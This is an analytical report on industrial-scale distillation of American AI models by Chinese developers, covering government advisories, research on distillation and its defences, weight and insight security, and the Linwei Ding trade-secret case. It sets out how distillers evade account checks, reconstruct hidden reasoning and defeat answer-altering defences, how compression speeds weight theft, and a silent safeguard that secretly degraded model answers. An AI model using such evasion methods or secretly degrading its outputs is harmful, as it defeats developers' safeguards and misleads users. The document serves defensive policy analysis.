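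The traffic averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account over those 45 days, which a working programmer could easily exceed. That helps explain how such a campaign can stay hidden for weeks. By its September report, Anthropic had seen much heavier use, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The September count of 151 million overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two cannot be added.

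Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* by the time the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute, who called distillation a widely adopted way of compressing models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime as a distiller too. The official denial came from the Chinese government in July and covered Chinese AI companies in general.

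### The joint advisory of September 2026

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation also accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

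The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it. That evidence shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much the data improved their models.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It lists twelve American models as ones DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August 2025 or later. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the models on the list. DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3 could explain part of the mismatch, but then the stated period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is open-weight, so Moonshot didn't need secret access to it.

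Two American accounts of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model of July, also do not obviously agree. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, the strongest public version of Claude, to train it. Anthropic, writing in the same month, says that the campaigns it had attributed since February targeted its Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The agencies may have had information from elsewhere.

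The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure is certainly incomplete, since it covers only the final training run of V3 and also excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments.

Some evidence of distillation comes from Chinese documents rather than from American companies or agencies. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Reuters found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models, partly to offset limits on their access to chips. These findings make it unlikely that Americans made up the practice, though a paper or job advertisement that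 mentions it does not prove that any particular campaign took place.

### China's reply, and what the law covers

China's Ministry of Commerce stated the country's official position in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on July 27, eleven days after the release of Kimi K3. The ministry said the accusations lacked any evidence or legal backing. It called them a double standard, saying it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also warned that China would take all necessary measures against any action that substantially harmed its interests.

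One of the ministry's arguments was that the American side had ignored the extremely short interval between the releases of American frontier models and Chinese ones. A short interval limits how much a developer can take from the newest American model. It is weaker evidence against distillation in general, because a student model can learn from older models for months and switch to a new teacher late in its training. MiniMax reportedly made such a switch within a day.

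The charge of a double standard has some merit as far as the technique is concerned. But Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it. An American company can therefore train on R1's outputs without using a false identity or breaking an agreement. The American complaint is about companies that evade a ban on access and then use the outputs in ways the seller forbids.

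Distillation itself is not illegal, and both Anthropic and the three agencies call it legitimate. The restrictions come mainly from contracts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service limit the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so a customer who does this may be in breach of contract. Enforcing that contract is harder when the customer is a company in another country that signed up through a reseller under a false name. Using stolen payment cards or API keys is a crime whatever the purpose, but prosecutors can more readily bring a case against the reseller than against the developer that ends up with the text.

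Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. At the time, Anthropic was asking the government for help. Stealing weights, by contrast, would ordinarily mean breaking into a computer system or abusing access to one, which is a crime in most countries. Distillation is therefore attractive to a company that also wants to sell its products abroad, because the company can defend the method as standard practice and dispute only how it got the data.

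### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic's February count sounds enormous, but it is small beside the text that goes into a large model. Assume that each exchange contains 2,000 tokens, counting both the prompt and the reply. Then

> 16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, might use 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek reported for V3. The three companies' exchanges together come to 0.2% of that. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 300 million tokens, or 0.002%.

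The result depends on the assumed length of each exchange. A coding agent resends the whole conversation with each request, so its exchanges can be many times longer, though most of the extra text is repetition. At 20,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would total 320 billion tokens, or 2.1% of the pretraining run. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 2% even at the shorter length. The agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of requests, which suggests an average in the thousands of tokens per request, or not far below.

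Nobody could build a frontier model from 32 billion tokens of text alone. A common rule of thumb, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, is that developers use a training budget most efficiently with about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, that many tokens would suit a model with 1.6 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Distillation shapes a model that someone has already trained. Pretraining gives the student its command of language, general knowledge and basic ability to program. The student then learns from the teacher's outputs how to apply these, for example how to plan a long coding task or check its own work. The accounts of the campaigns describe two methods used after pretraining. Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on selected replies, and DeepSeek used Claude's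 grades for reinforcement learning.

The data can be cheap compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. At an assumed average price of $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000. Computing power is more of a constraint, but the amount needed depends on the method. Training on a token takes about the same computing power at any stage, so one pass through the 32 billion tokens would take about 0.2% as much as the 15-trillion-token run. Reinforcement learning takes more, because the student has to generate many attempts for each one it learns from.

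Chip controls probably limit a distiller more by restricting pretraining, which has to come first, and reinforcement learning than by restricting the copying itself. The American company's own computers generate the teacher's answers, and fine-tuning on them takes little compute by industry standards. Anthropic, however, claims in support of export controls that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips.

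A group that cannot afford pretraining can download an open-weight model and distill a closed one into it. Distillation is therefore available to many more groups than the seven companies Anthropic named, although they would still need hardware to train a large student and enough skill to choose and filter the data. A criminal group that only wants to use a strong model can more easily download an open-weight model that another company has already trained by distillation.

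The distiller also has to wait for access to the teacher. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Distillation may not be a substitute for theft when a developer is still testing a model or sells it only to selected customers. But restricted access can fail. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for two weeks, which would have been long enough to collect a substantial set of its answers.

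## How much of a model distillation recovers, and what limits it

The results of distillation experiments vary widely. Some student models come close to their teacher's scores in difficult mathematics, while others copy little more than their teacher's tone. The result depends mainly on which skills the experimenters copied, how good the student already was, and whether they tested it on the copied skills or on different ones.

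### From copied style to copied reasoning

In early 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training small open models on its answers. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested the idea on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, rated about 70% of the small models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

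On tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, facts from Wikipedia and programming, the students scored no better than before training, and sometimes worse, however much ChatGPT text they had trained on. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong, and the crowd workers missed the errors.

Copying one narrow skill worked far better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling one factual test, and a student model trained on them soon approached ChatGPT's score on it. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding more ChatGPT text to the training data. The researchers concluded that copying everything ChatGPT could do would take a far more diverse dataset, closer in size to the one used for pretraining.

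Those students trained on ordinary answers, before models wrote out long reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) showed how much training on reasoning adds. DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 training samples, roughly three-quarters of them with worked reasoning, and trained several smaller open models on them. It also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning alone.

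| Test | Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model did better on every test and reached 87% to 97% of R1's score with about a twentieth of its parameters. But DeepSeek owned R1, so it had the full reasoning traces that developers of closed models now hide. The tests also cover the same kinds of problem as the training samples.

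Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. When they trained models on the same mathematics questions by each method, reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case. The results may differ because their largest teacher had 14 billion parameters and DeepSeek's had 671 billion, and a student has less to gain from a teacher only slightly better than itself.

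The best results came from distilling first and then applying reinforcement learning. Distillation increased the number of problems the student model could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to solve them on the first attempt. A competitor with enough computing power would presumably use both, so experiments that stop after distillation probably understate what it can achieve.

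### Skills that transfer and skills that don't

Reporting a student's score as a percentage of its teacher's can make distillation look more effective than it was, because the student may already have scored well before distillation. Suppose a model scores 60 before distillation and 72 afterwards, and its teacher scores 80. The student now has 90% of the teacher's score, but distillation closed only 60% of the original 20-point gap.

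*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) uses this second measure for a summarization model with under a billion parameters. Distillation closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source. Gudibande and colleagues had found the same pattern on a larger scale three years earlier, when their student models copied the form of ChatGPT's answers more easily than the accuracy.

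Students also do worse on tasks unlike those they trained on. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), researchers trained a student with 8 billion parameters on 37 examples of its teacher's successful work, then tested it on 44 tasks of a different kind. The teacher completed 20 of them, and the student completed about half as many (9 in one run and 11 in another). Although that is a lot to gain from 37 examples, the student would be a poor replacement for the teacher.

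Narrow training can even make a student worse at other tasks. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) describes students that trained only on school-level word problems and then scored below their starting model on other tests, even when the teacher was stronger. Adding 10% of broader data fixed this. A student with 8 billion parameters then beat its starting model on all five benchmarks. It also matched a teacher four times its size on two sets of competition problems when each model had eight attempts.

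Broad training data does not preserve all of a model's earlier knowledge and skills. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined models trained to reason, including several distilled from R1. They improved greatly in mathematics and logic and forgot little overall, but they lost a moderate amount of factual knowledge and did much worse on questions about culture.

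How much these losses matter depends on the attacker. A company that wants to sell a general assistant needs a student model that is good at almost everything. Someone who wants a model for one kind of hacking can accept a student that has lost unrelated knowledge, such as history and geography, and needs far less data to train it.

Some methods that transfer skills more broadly need the teacher's probabilities, which an API seldom returns. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a reply and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares this with training on text the teacher wrote. When the teachers were much larger than the student, training on their text recovered more of the copied skills but damaged other skills more, particularly in tasks with many steps.

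Distillation during pretraining also seems to generalise well. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that it improved a student's predictions by up to 8.9% on text unlike its training data and by up to 4.3% on similar text. This is good evidence that distillation can teach more than the tasks being copied. But the usual method requires the teacher's probabilities across an enormous body of text.

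### What a distiller needs besides the answers

The student model has to be good enough to follow the teacher, because a solution it cannot continue is much less useful for training it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed models the first quarter, half or three-quarters of a correct solution and asked them to finish it. A model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, and one with 4 billion succeeded 91.9% of the time.

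How well distillation works depends on more than the size of the student model. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), researchers trained several models of about the same size on reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The method worked very well for Qwen3-8B, but after the same training Olmo-3-7B gave valid reasoning for only 22% of school mathematics problems.

A student can also be too well trained to benefit from simply copying a teacher. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) found that training on a larger model's solutions made Qwen3-8B worse at programming, while a less thoroughly trained student improved on several tests. Having the teacher and student write the training data together gave better results. A developer near the frontier would probably have to adapt a rival's answers to its own model in a similar way. It would still want the best teacher available. *Revisiting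 the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that much stronger teachers usually helped more, although some students scored lower after distillation than before.

Most of these students had fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so we cannot use the percentages to estimate how much of Claude a Chinese flagship model has absorbed. Larger students may learn more from the same data, as the trend that Li and colleagues found suggests, or they may already have most of the knowledge in it.

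The distiller also needs computing power for the reinforcement learning that follows, which Javaheri and colleagues describe as the most demanding part of training after pretraining. And it has to wait until the teacher model is available. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect the data and train on it, since Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 on July 16. K3 performed well, but it beat Fable 5 on only about a third of Moonshot's own benchmarks.

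A distiller cannot copy answers that the teacher refuses to give. Fable's safeguards against hacking led Z.AI to use other teachers for training data on that subject. Such refusals might help explain why Moonshot's K3 ranked near the top in general tests yet never took full control of a target in the joint British and American tests. Moonshot may also have spent less on training K3 to hack. General programming skill helps with hacking too, so refusing hacking requests slows a distiller but doesn't fully prevent its model from learning to hack.

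Any dangerous ability the student acquires probably comes without the teacher's safeguards, which Anthropic considers unlikely to survive distillation. In that respect, a successful distiller is in much the same position as someone who steals the weights.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and said it made development significantly faster and cheaper. In a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne in November, a US official similarly said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. The American view supports tighter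 restrictions, while the claim that distillation was only one factor protects the companies' reputation.

The Washington policy organisation SCSP takes a position between them in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It treats the campaigns as a serious threat but recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains. It warns that "convergence does not establish causation", because benchmark scores cannot show how much of a company's progress is its own and how much came from distillation.

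The timing in SCSP's own report gives some support to the view that distillation is one factor among several. The report reads Epoch AI's index as showing that the Chinese lag fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns began no later than late 2024, so most of the catching up happened before the period they describe, and the lag grew during it. This evidence is far from conclusive, because earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed and the lag might have grown more without the later campaigns.

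Part of the dispute may have no factual answer, because distillation and a developer's other work make each other more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distillation raises a weak base model's score from 20 to 30 and a strong one's from 40 to 70. A company that goes from the weak base model to the distilled strong one gains 50 points. Distillation accounts for 10 of them if it comes before the improvement to the base model and 30 if it comes after. An official who asks what the company would lose without distillation will count 30 points and call it the main cause, while an engineer who remembers the 10 points it added to the earlier base model will disagree, though both are using correct numbers.

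A better-defined question is how much worse a particular Chinese model would be if its developer had never trained on American outputs. The developer could answer it by training two copies of its base model, one with those outputs and one without, and testing both. Outsiders could run a smaller version of this experiment with an open base model and a set of transcripts from a reseller. Some Chinese developers also publish their base models, which haven't gone through the later stages of training, and outsiders can test those. A base model that rivalled its American counterparts would show that its developer had done much of the work itself, although text written by American models is now common on the web and may have entered its pretraining data.

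The most convincing evidence would come from what happened after an American company cut off a distillation campaign. If the next Chinese model stalled in the skills the campaign had targeted while improving in others, distillation must have mattered a great deal. If the model kept improving at everything, distillation probably hadn't mattered much.

According to AsiaOne, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in a November 2024 paper that it had turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by others.

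### Checking accounts

The American agencies advise developers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription price would suggest, new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also want companies to compare records, because distillers spread their requests over several providers and automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. Javaheri and colleagues think that current checks across many requests mostly detect distillation campaigns after the fact. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much data such checks have kept from distillers.

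These checks can also catch honest customers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 3,500 belong to distillers, and its test catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 3,150 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers. If the company closes every flagged account, roughly three out of four closures will be mistakes. If it asks for proof of identity instead, the mistakes do less harm, but distillers who already use false identities may get through.

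Looking for patterns across requests also requires keeping records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, mainly to detect hacking and weapons work spread over many requests. The same records could reveal distillation, but customers whose contracts or regulators forbid keeping any data would lose access or privacy. The legal research organisation LawAI argues that policy should focus on illegitimate access to models, since poorly targeted rules against distillation could harm Americans and distort competition.

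### Hiding the reasoning

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of changing or cutting a teacher model's answers. The teacher had 14 billion parameters, each student had 7 billion, and every student trained on replies to the same 10,000 prompts. Only removing the reasoning made a large difference. The student trained without it scored 31.4% in mathematics, compared with 67.8% for a student trained on the full replies. Its programming score did not fall, probably because a finished program already contains most of the steps needed to write it.

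Hiding all of a model's reasoning would also spoil the service for users who want to see how it solved a problem, so developers tend to show a summary instead. Anthropic's defences combine such summaries with rewriting the comments a model makes between steps of a task. To measure their effect, Anthropic trained base models on real transcripts with and without the defences. According to rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the trained models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

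Anthropic's test may overstate the protection, because Javaheri and colleagues report that it stopped at distillation, with no further training. They reconstructed approximate reasoning from the summaries of three commercial models and trained student models on it. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on full reasoning in the two cases where the researchers could compare them. The students had only 3 billion parameters, and the tests covered only mathematics. But the same problem applies to larger models, because a summary that explains a solution to a customer can also help train a student model.

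Hidden reasoning can also leak outright. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move reasoning traces between models. A developer that relies on hiding the reasoning therefore has to secure it.

With this defence, honest users see less of what the model is doing. thezvi regards that as a real loss but accepts it to prevent distillation. People who supervise agents lose the most, since mistakes often first become visible in the reasoning.

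### Altering the answers

A developer can also leave the reasoning visible but make it less useful for training. Rewording the replies did not achieve this in Jiang's tests, where the student trained on the most heavily reworded replies scored 69.4% in mathematics, compared with 67.8% for the student trained on the originals. Replacing 30% of the replies with wrong answers, which no company could do in a service it sells, lowered the student's conversation rating from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its programming score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%.

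More targeted changes have done better. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports lower scores even for students that were already capable, and *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tests changes of style that include dead ends and distractions. But a real distiller can ask the same question again and compare the replies. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon et al., 2026) points out that researchers have usually tested such defences only against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the reply.

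A copier can also keep training the student after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues tested this against a well-known defence called antidistillation sampling, which changes the teacher's choice of words in ways meant to mislead a student. Versions that lowered the teacher's score by 10% and 30% hurt the student at first, but after reinforcement learning it was almost as good as a student trained on unaltered answers. The damage lasted only with a version that lowered the teacher's score by 86%, which made the teacher perform too badly to be worth copying. The researchers think even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

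The American agencies recommend subtly altering the replies only for suspected distillers. That spares most customers, but anyone wrongly suspected gets worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains that when Claude Fable 5's filters detect a request related to distillation, hacking, or biology and chemistry, Anthropic has the weaker Opus 4.8 answer and tells the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, though the hacking and biology filters were already frustrating some users. The figure covers all the filters, so the share of honest customers whom Anthropic mistook for distillers is unknown.

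Fable had a separate safeguard that secretly made it less useful for developing frontier models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Willison (2026), who believed it was the first silent intervention the company had announced. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic promised to make it visible (WinBuzzer, 2026). Their reaction suggests that secretly degrading answers can reduce trust in a developer even among customers who never receive a degraded answer. A visible intervention avoids this problem, but it also lets distillers know to try another account.

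### Restricting who can use the model

Limited release works better than any of these filters against outside distillers, because they cannot query the model at all. It also burdens honest users the most, since everyone outside the chosen group goes without. Javaheri and colleagues favour blocking answers in one dangerous field and leaving the rest of the model available. That mostly affects security professionals and biologists, and a developer can reduce the burden on them by giving vetted customers a less restricted version.

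### Protecting the API and the weights together

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones already include whatever their developers gained by distillation, so treating distillation as a further reason that weight security is pointless may count the same substitute twice. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind with the help of Claude's answers, those answers don't shorten the 93 days any further. Distillation could matter beyond these estimates if a company kept a better distilled model to itself, but an attacker outside the company would then have to steal that model.

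Better API protection makes weight security more valuable. In the earlier worked example, the measure only breaks even when the lead is four months. If API defences extended that lead to six months, the measure would prevent 12 units of harm at a cost of 8. Theft may also become more likely, since Anthropic, according to rud.is, expects its weights to become a more attractive target as it blocks other ways of getting its models' capabilities.

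This also means that the dispute over how much distillation contributes to China's progress need not be settled first. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models keep up, effective API defences would lengthen the lead over them considerably, and thieves would have much more to gain from stealing the weights. If it is a minor reason, stopping it would barely change the lead, and the weights would be worth about as much to a thief as they are now.

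So distillation is a reason to protect the API as well as the weights, though not always equally. For a model on general sale, account checks are a sensible place to start because they cost less than SL4 and also catch fraud. For a model its developer has not released, weight security should come first because outsiders have no API to query.

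## Leaked know-how and staff who change employers

Account checks and limited releases can keep outsiders from copying a model's answers, but they don't stop researchers who move to a rival from taking along some knowledge of how their old employer trains its models. The law mostly allows this. If enough of this knowledge spreads, a competitor might train an equally good model without access to the original model's weights.

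The most detailed study of the problem is a RAND report from July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It defines algorithmic insights as know-how that materially improves AI systems, excluding weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public, and divides them into three groups. The first group concerns training and includes new architectures and better ways to clean data. The second applies after the main training run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The third makes finished models cheaper or better to run, for instance by having a small model draft text that a large one checks.

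### What makes an insight easy to leak

How easily an insight leaks depends partly on its size. A colleague can explain a new prompt format in a sentence or two, while a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The risk also depends on how many people need the insight for their work, since each of them could leak it, and on whether it is held in source code, a slide deck or somebody's memory, because a spy needs different methods for each.

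The report's fourth property is observability, or how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, every competitor knows that such models are possible and useful.

An insight's value to whoever gets it also depends on how easily it transfers to other models and hardware, and on how long it gives an advantage before a better technique replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They found no strong relation between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop thought that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, could have leaked through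 an overheard phone call.

The researchers list 44 attack vectors. They took 38 from RAND's report on weights and added six that matter mainly because people can communicate insights:

- former employees who share what they know
- conversations designed to draw secrets out of staff
- surveillance from outside a building
- hidden recording devices inside it
- people looking over a researcher's shoulder
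- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away

Twenty experts helped to assess these, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by filling in worksheets. They considered spying through people the greatest threat. They also judged that every class of attacker, including amateurs, could feasibly use several of the vectors, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

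The panel was better qualified to judge how secrets leak than how much a leaked secret would help a rival, because most participants worked in some branch of security and RAND lists AI research as the expertise of only one. The report does not estimate the damage from losing any particular insight, so it is stronger evidence that know-how leaks than that leaked know-how can replace stolen weights.

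### Protecting insights costs more than protecting weights

The report proposes five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which address the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level requires everything in the corresponding weight level, plus additional measures.

| Level | Some of the added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, private copies of AI models for internal tests | Minimal |
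| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codenames, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, strict travel rules, reporting of personal relationships | Likely to reshape the organisation |
| ISL5 | No remote work on protected insights, staff confined to one top compartment, living quarters on site | Severe |

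The main principle is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The report illustrates this with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data and wants to know how another team's training recipe responds to different mixtures of data. At ISL3, she gets a summary that leaves out the recipe, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. At ISL4, two members of the other team must approve her request, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she does not know who works on the other team.

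A company that worked this way would probably leak less, but it would also discover less, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, which few staff need to read. The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about whether stronger measures were worthwhile. Participants from traditional cybersecurity were more doubtful about soundproof rooms and shielded buildings than those from intelligence work.

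### A file of 1.4 terabytes and a page of notes

Size is the main practical difference between the two assets. A closed model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, would take up

> 2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes

The table compares how long it takes to send such a file with how long it takes to send two kinds of know-how, assuming 40 bytes per line of code and 3,000 bytes per page.

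| What someone sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1.4 terabytes | 3.1 hours | 13 days |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 0.016 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| A page of notes | 3 kilobytes | 0.00002 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

A developer can use this difference by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Customers mostly receive text, which takes up little space. At four bytes per token, a connection of 10 megabits per second carries about 310,000 tokens a second, so a limit at that speed need not inconvenience anyone if the servers produce fewer tokens than that. Images and video need a higher limit, which gives less protection.

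The limit on outgoing data gives the defender time to notice a theft, though it does not prevent one. Suppose a security team has a 20% chance of spotting an unauthorised transfer on any given day. A three-hour transfer would escape notice 97% of the time, while a 13-day transfer would escape only about 5% of the time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression can make weights much smaller, so such limits give defenders less time than the original file size suggests. If the file shrank to a quarter of its size, the transfer would take a little over three days instead of 13, and the thief's chance of escaping notice would rise to nearly half. The developer would then need a lower limit or faster detection, as well as measures against anyone carrying a storage device out of the building.

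Such a limit can't protect a short insight. Any connection that carries answers to customers could also carry a page of notes, and an employee who remembers the page doesn't need a connection. A company may therefore be able to protect its weights even if it can't keep its methods secret.

### How know-how moves legally

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, where employers cannot normally stop staff from joining a competitor. Since 1872 the state has voided contracts that bar people from practising their profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. A law that took effect in 2024 extends the rule to agreements signed in other states. California employers rely instead on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law, which forbids taking or using particular secrets but leaves people free to use their general skill and experience. In Britain,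 where Google DeepMind is based, courts will enforce a non-compete clause if they consider it reasonable.

Groups of researchers can change employers together. In January 2020, OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves with more computing power, data and parameters. Four of the ten researchers who wrote it co-founded Anthropic the following year. Anyone could read the paper, but the new company also gained people who had run the experiments.

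Some of what departing staff know never appears in papers. RAND's workshop discussed the value of knowing what does not work. A new employee who steers a team away from a failed approach may save it months of experiments without handing over a document or describing a successful method. The former employer would find this very hard to detect, let alone prove in court.

Developers also share many insights deliberately. The examples in RAND's appendix, from the transformer to methods for running models faster, come almost entirely from public research papers. Researchers share further details at conferences and social events, and may not recognise which details their employer considers secret.

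### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre plans

The best-known criminal case involves documents rather than memories. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, he began taking confidential files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he took thousands of pages. The pages described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and some covered the design of Google's own chips.

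A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice said he had promised, in an application to a Chinese talent programme, to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Chhabria upheld the theft counts, although the evidence showed the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

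On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, minus one day. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

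It is unclear whether anyone else gained from the files. Ding's lawyer said at the trial that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the company Ding founded in Shanghai, and on four others, including an incubator that had given it seed money. The department said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. That wording doesn't establish that the company built anything with Google's plans. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

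To use the plans, a recipient would have needed the means to buy thousands of chips or to get a chip design manufactured. A criminal group that wanted an unrestricted model would have gained nothing from them. Because Ding copied files, the case is also weak evidence about whether companies can stop employees from passing on what they remember. Restrictions on copying might have stopped him, but they would not stop an engineer who learned how Google's systems worked and left.

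### xAI's claims against OpenAI

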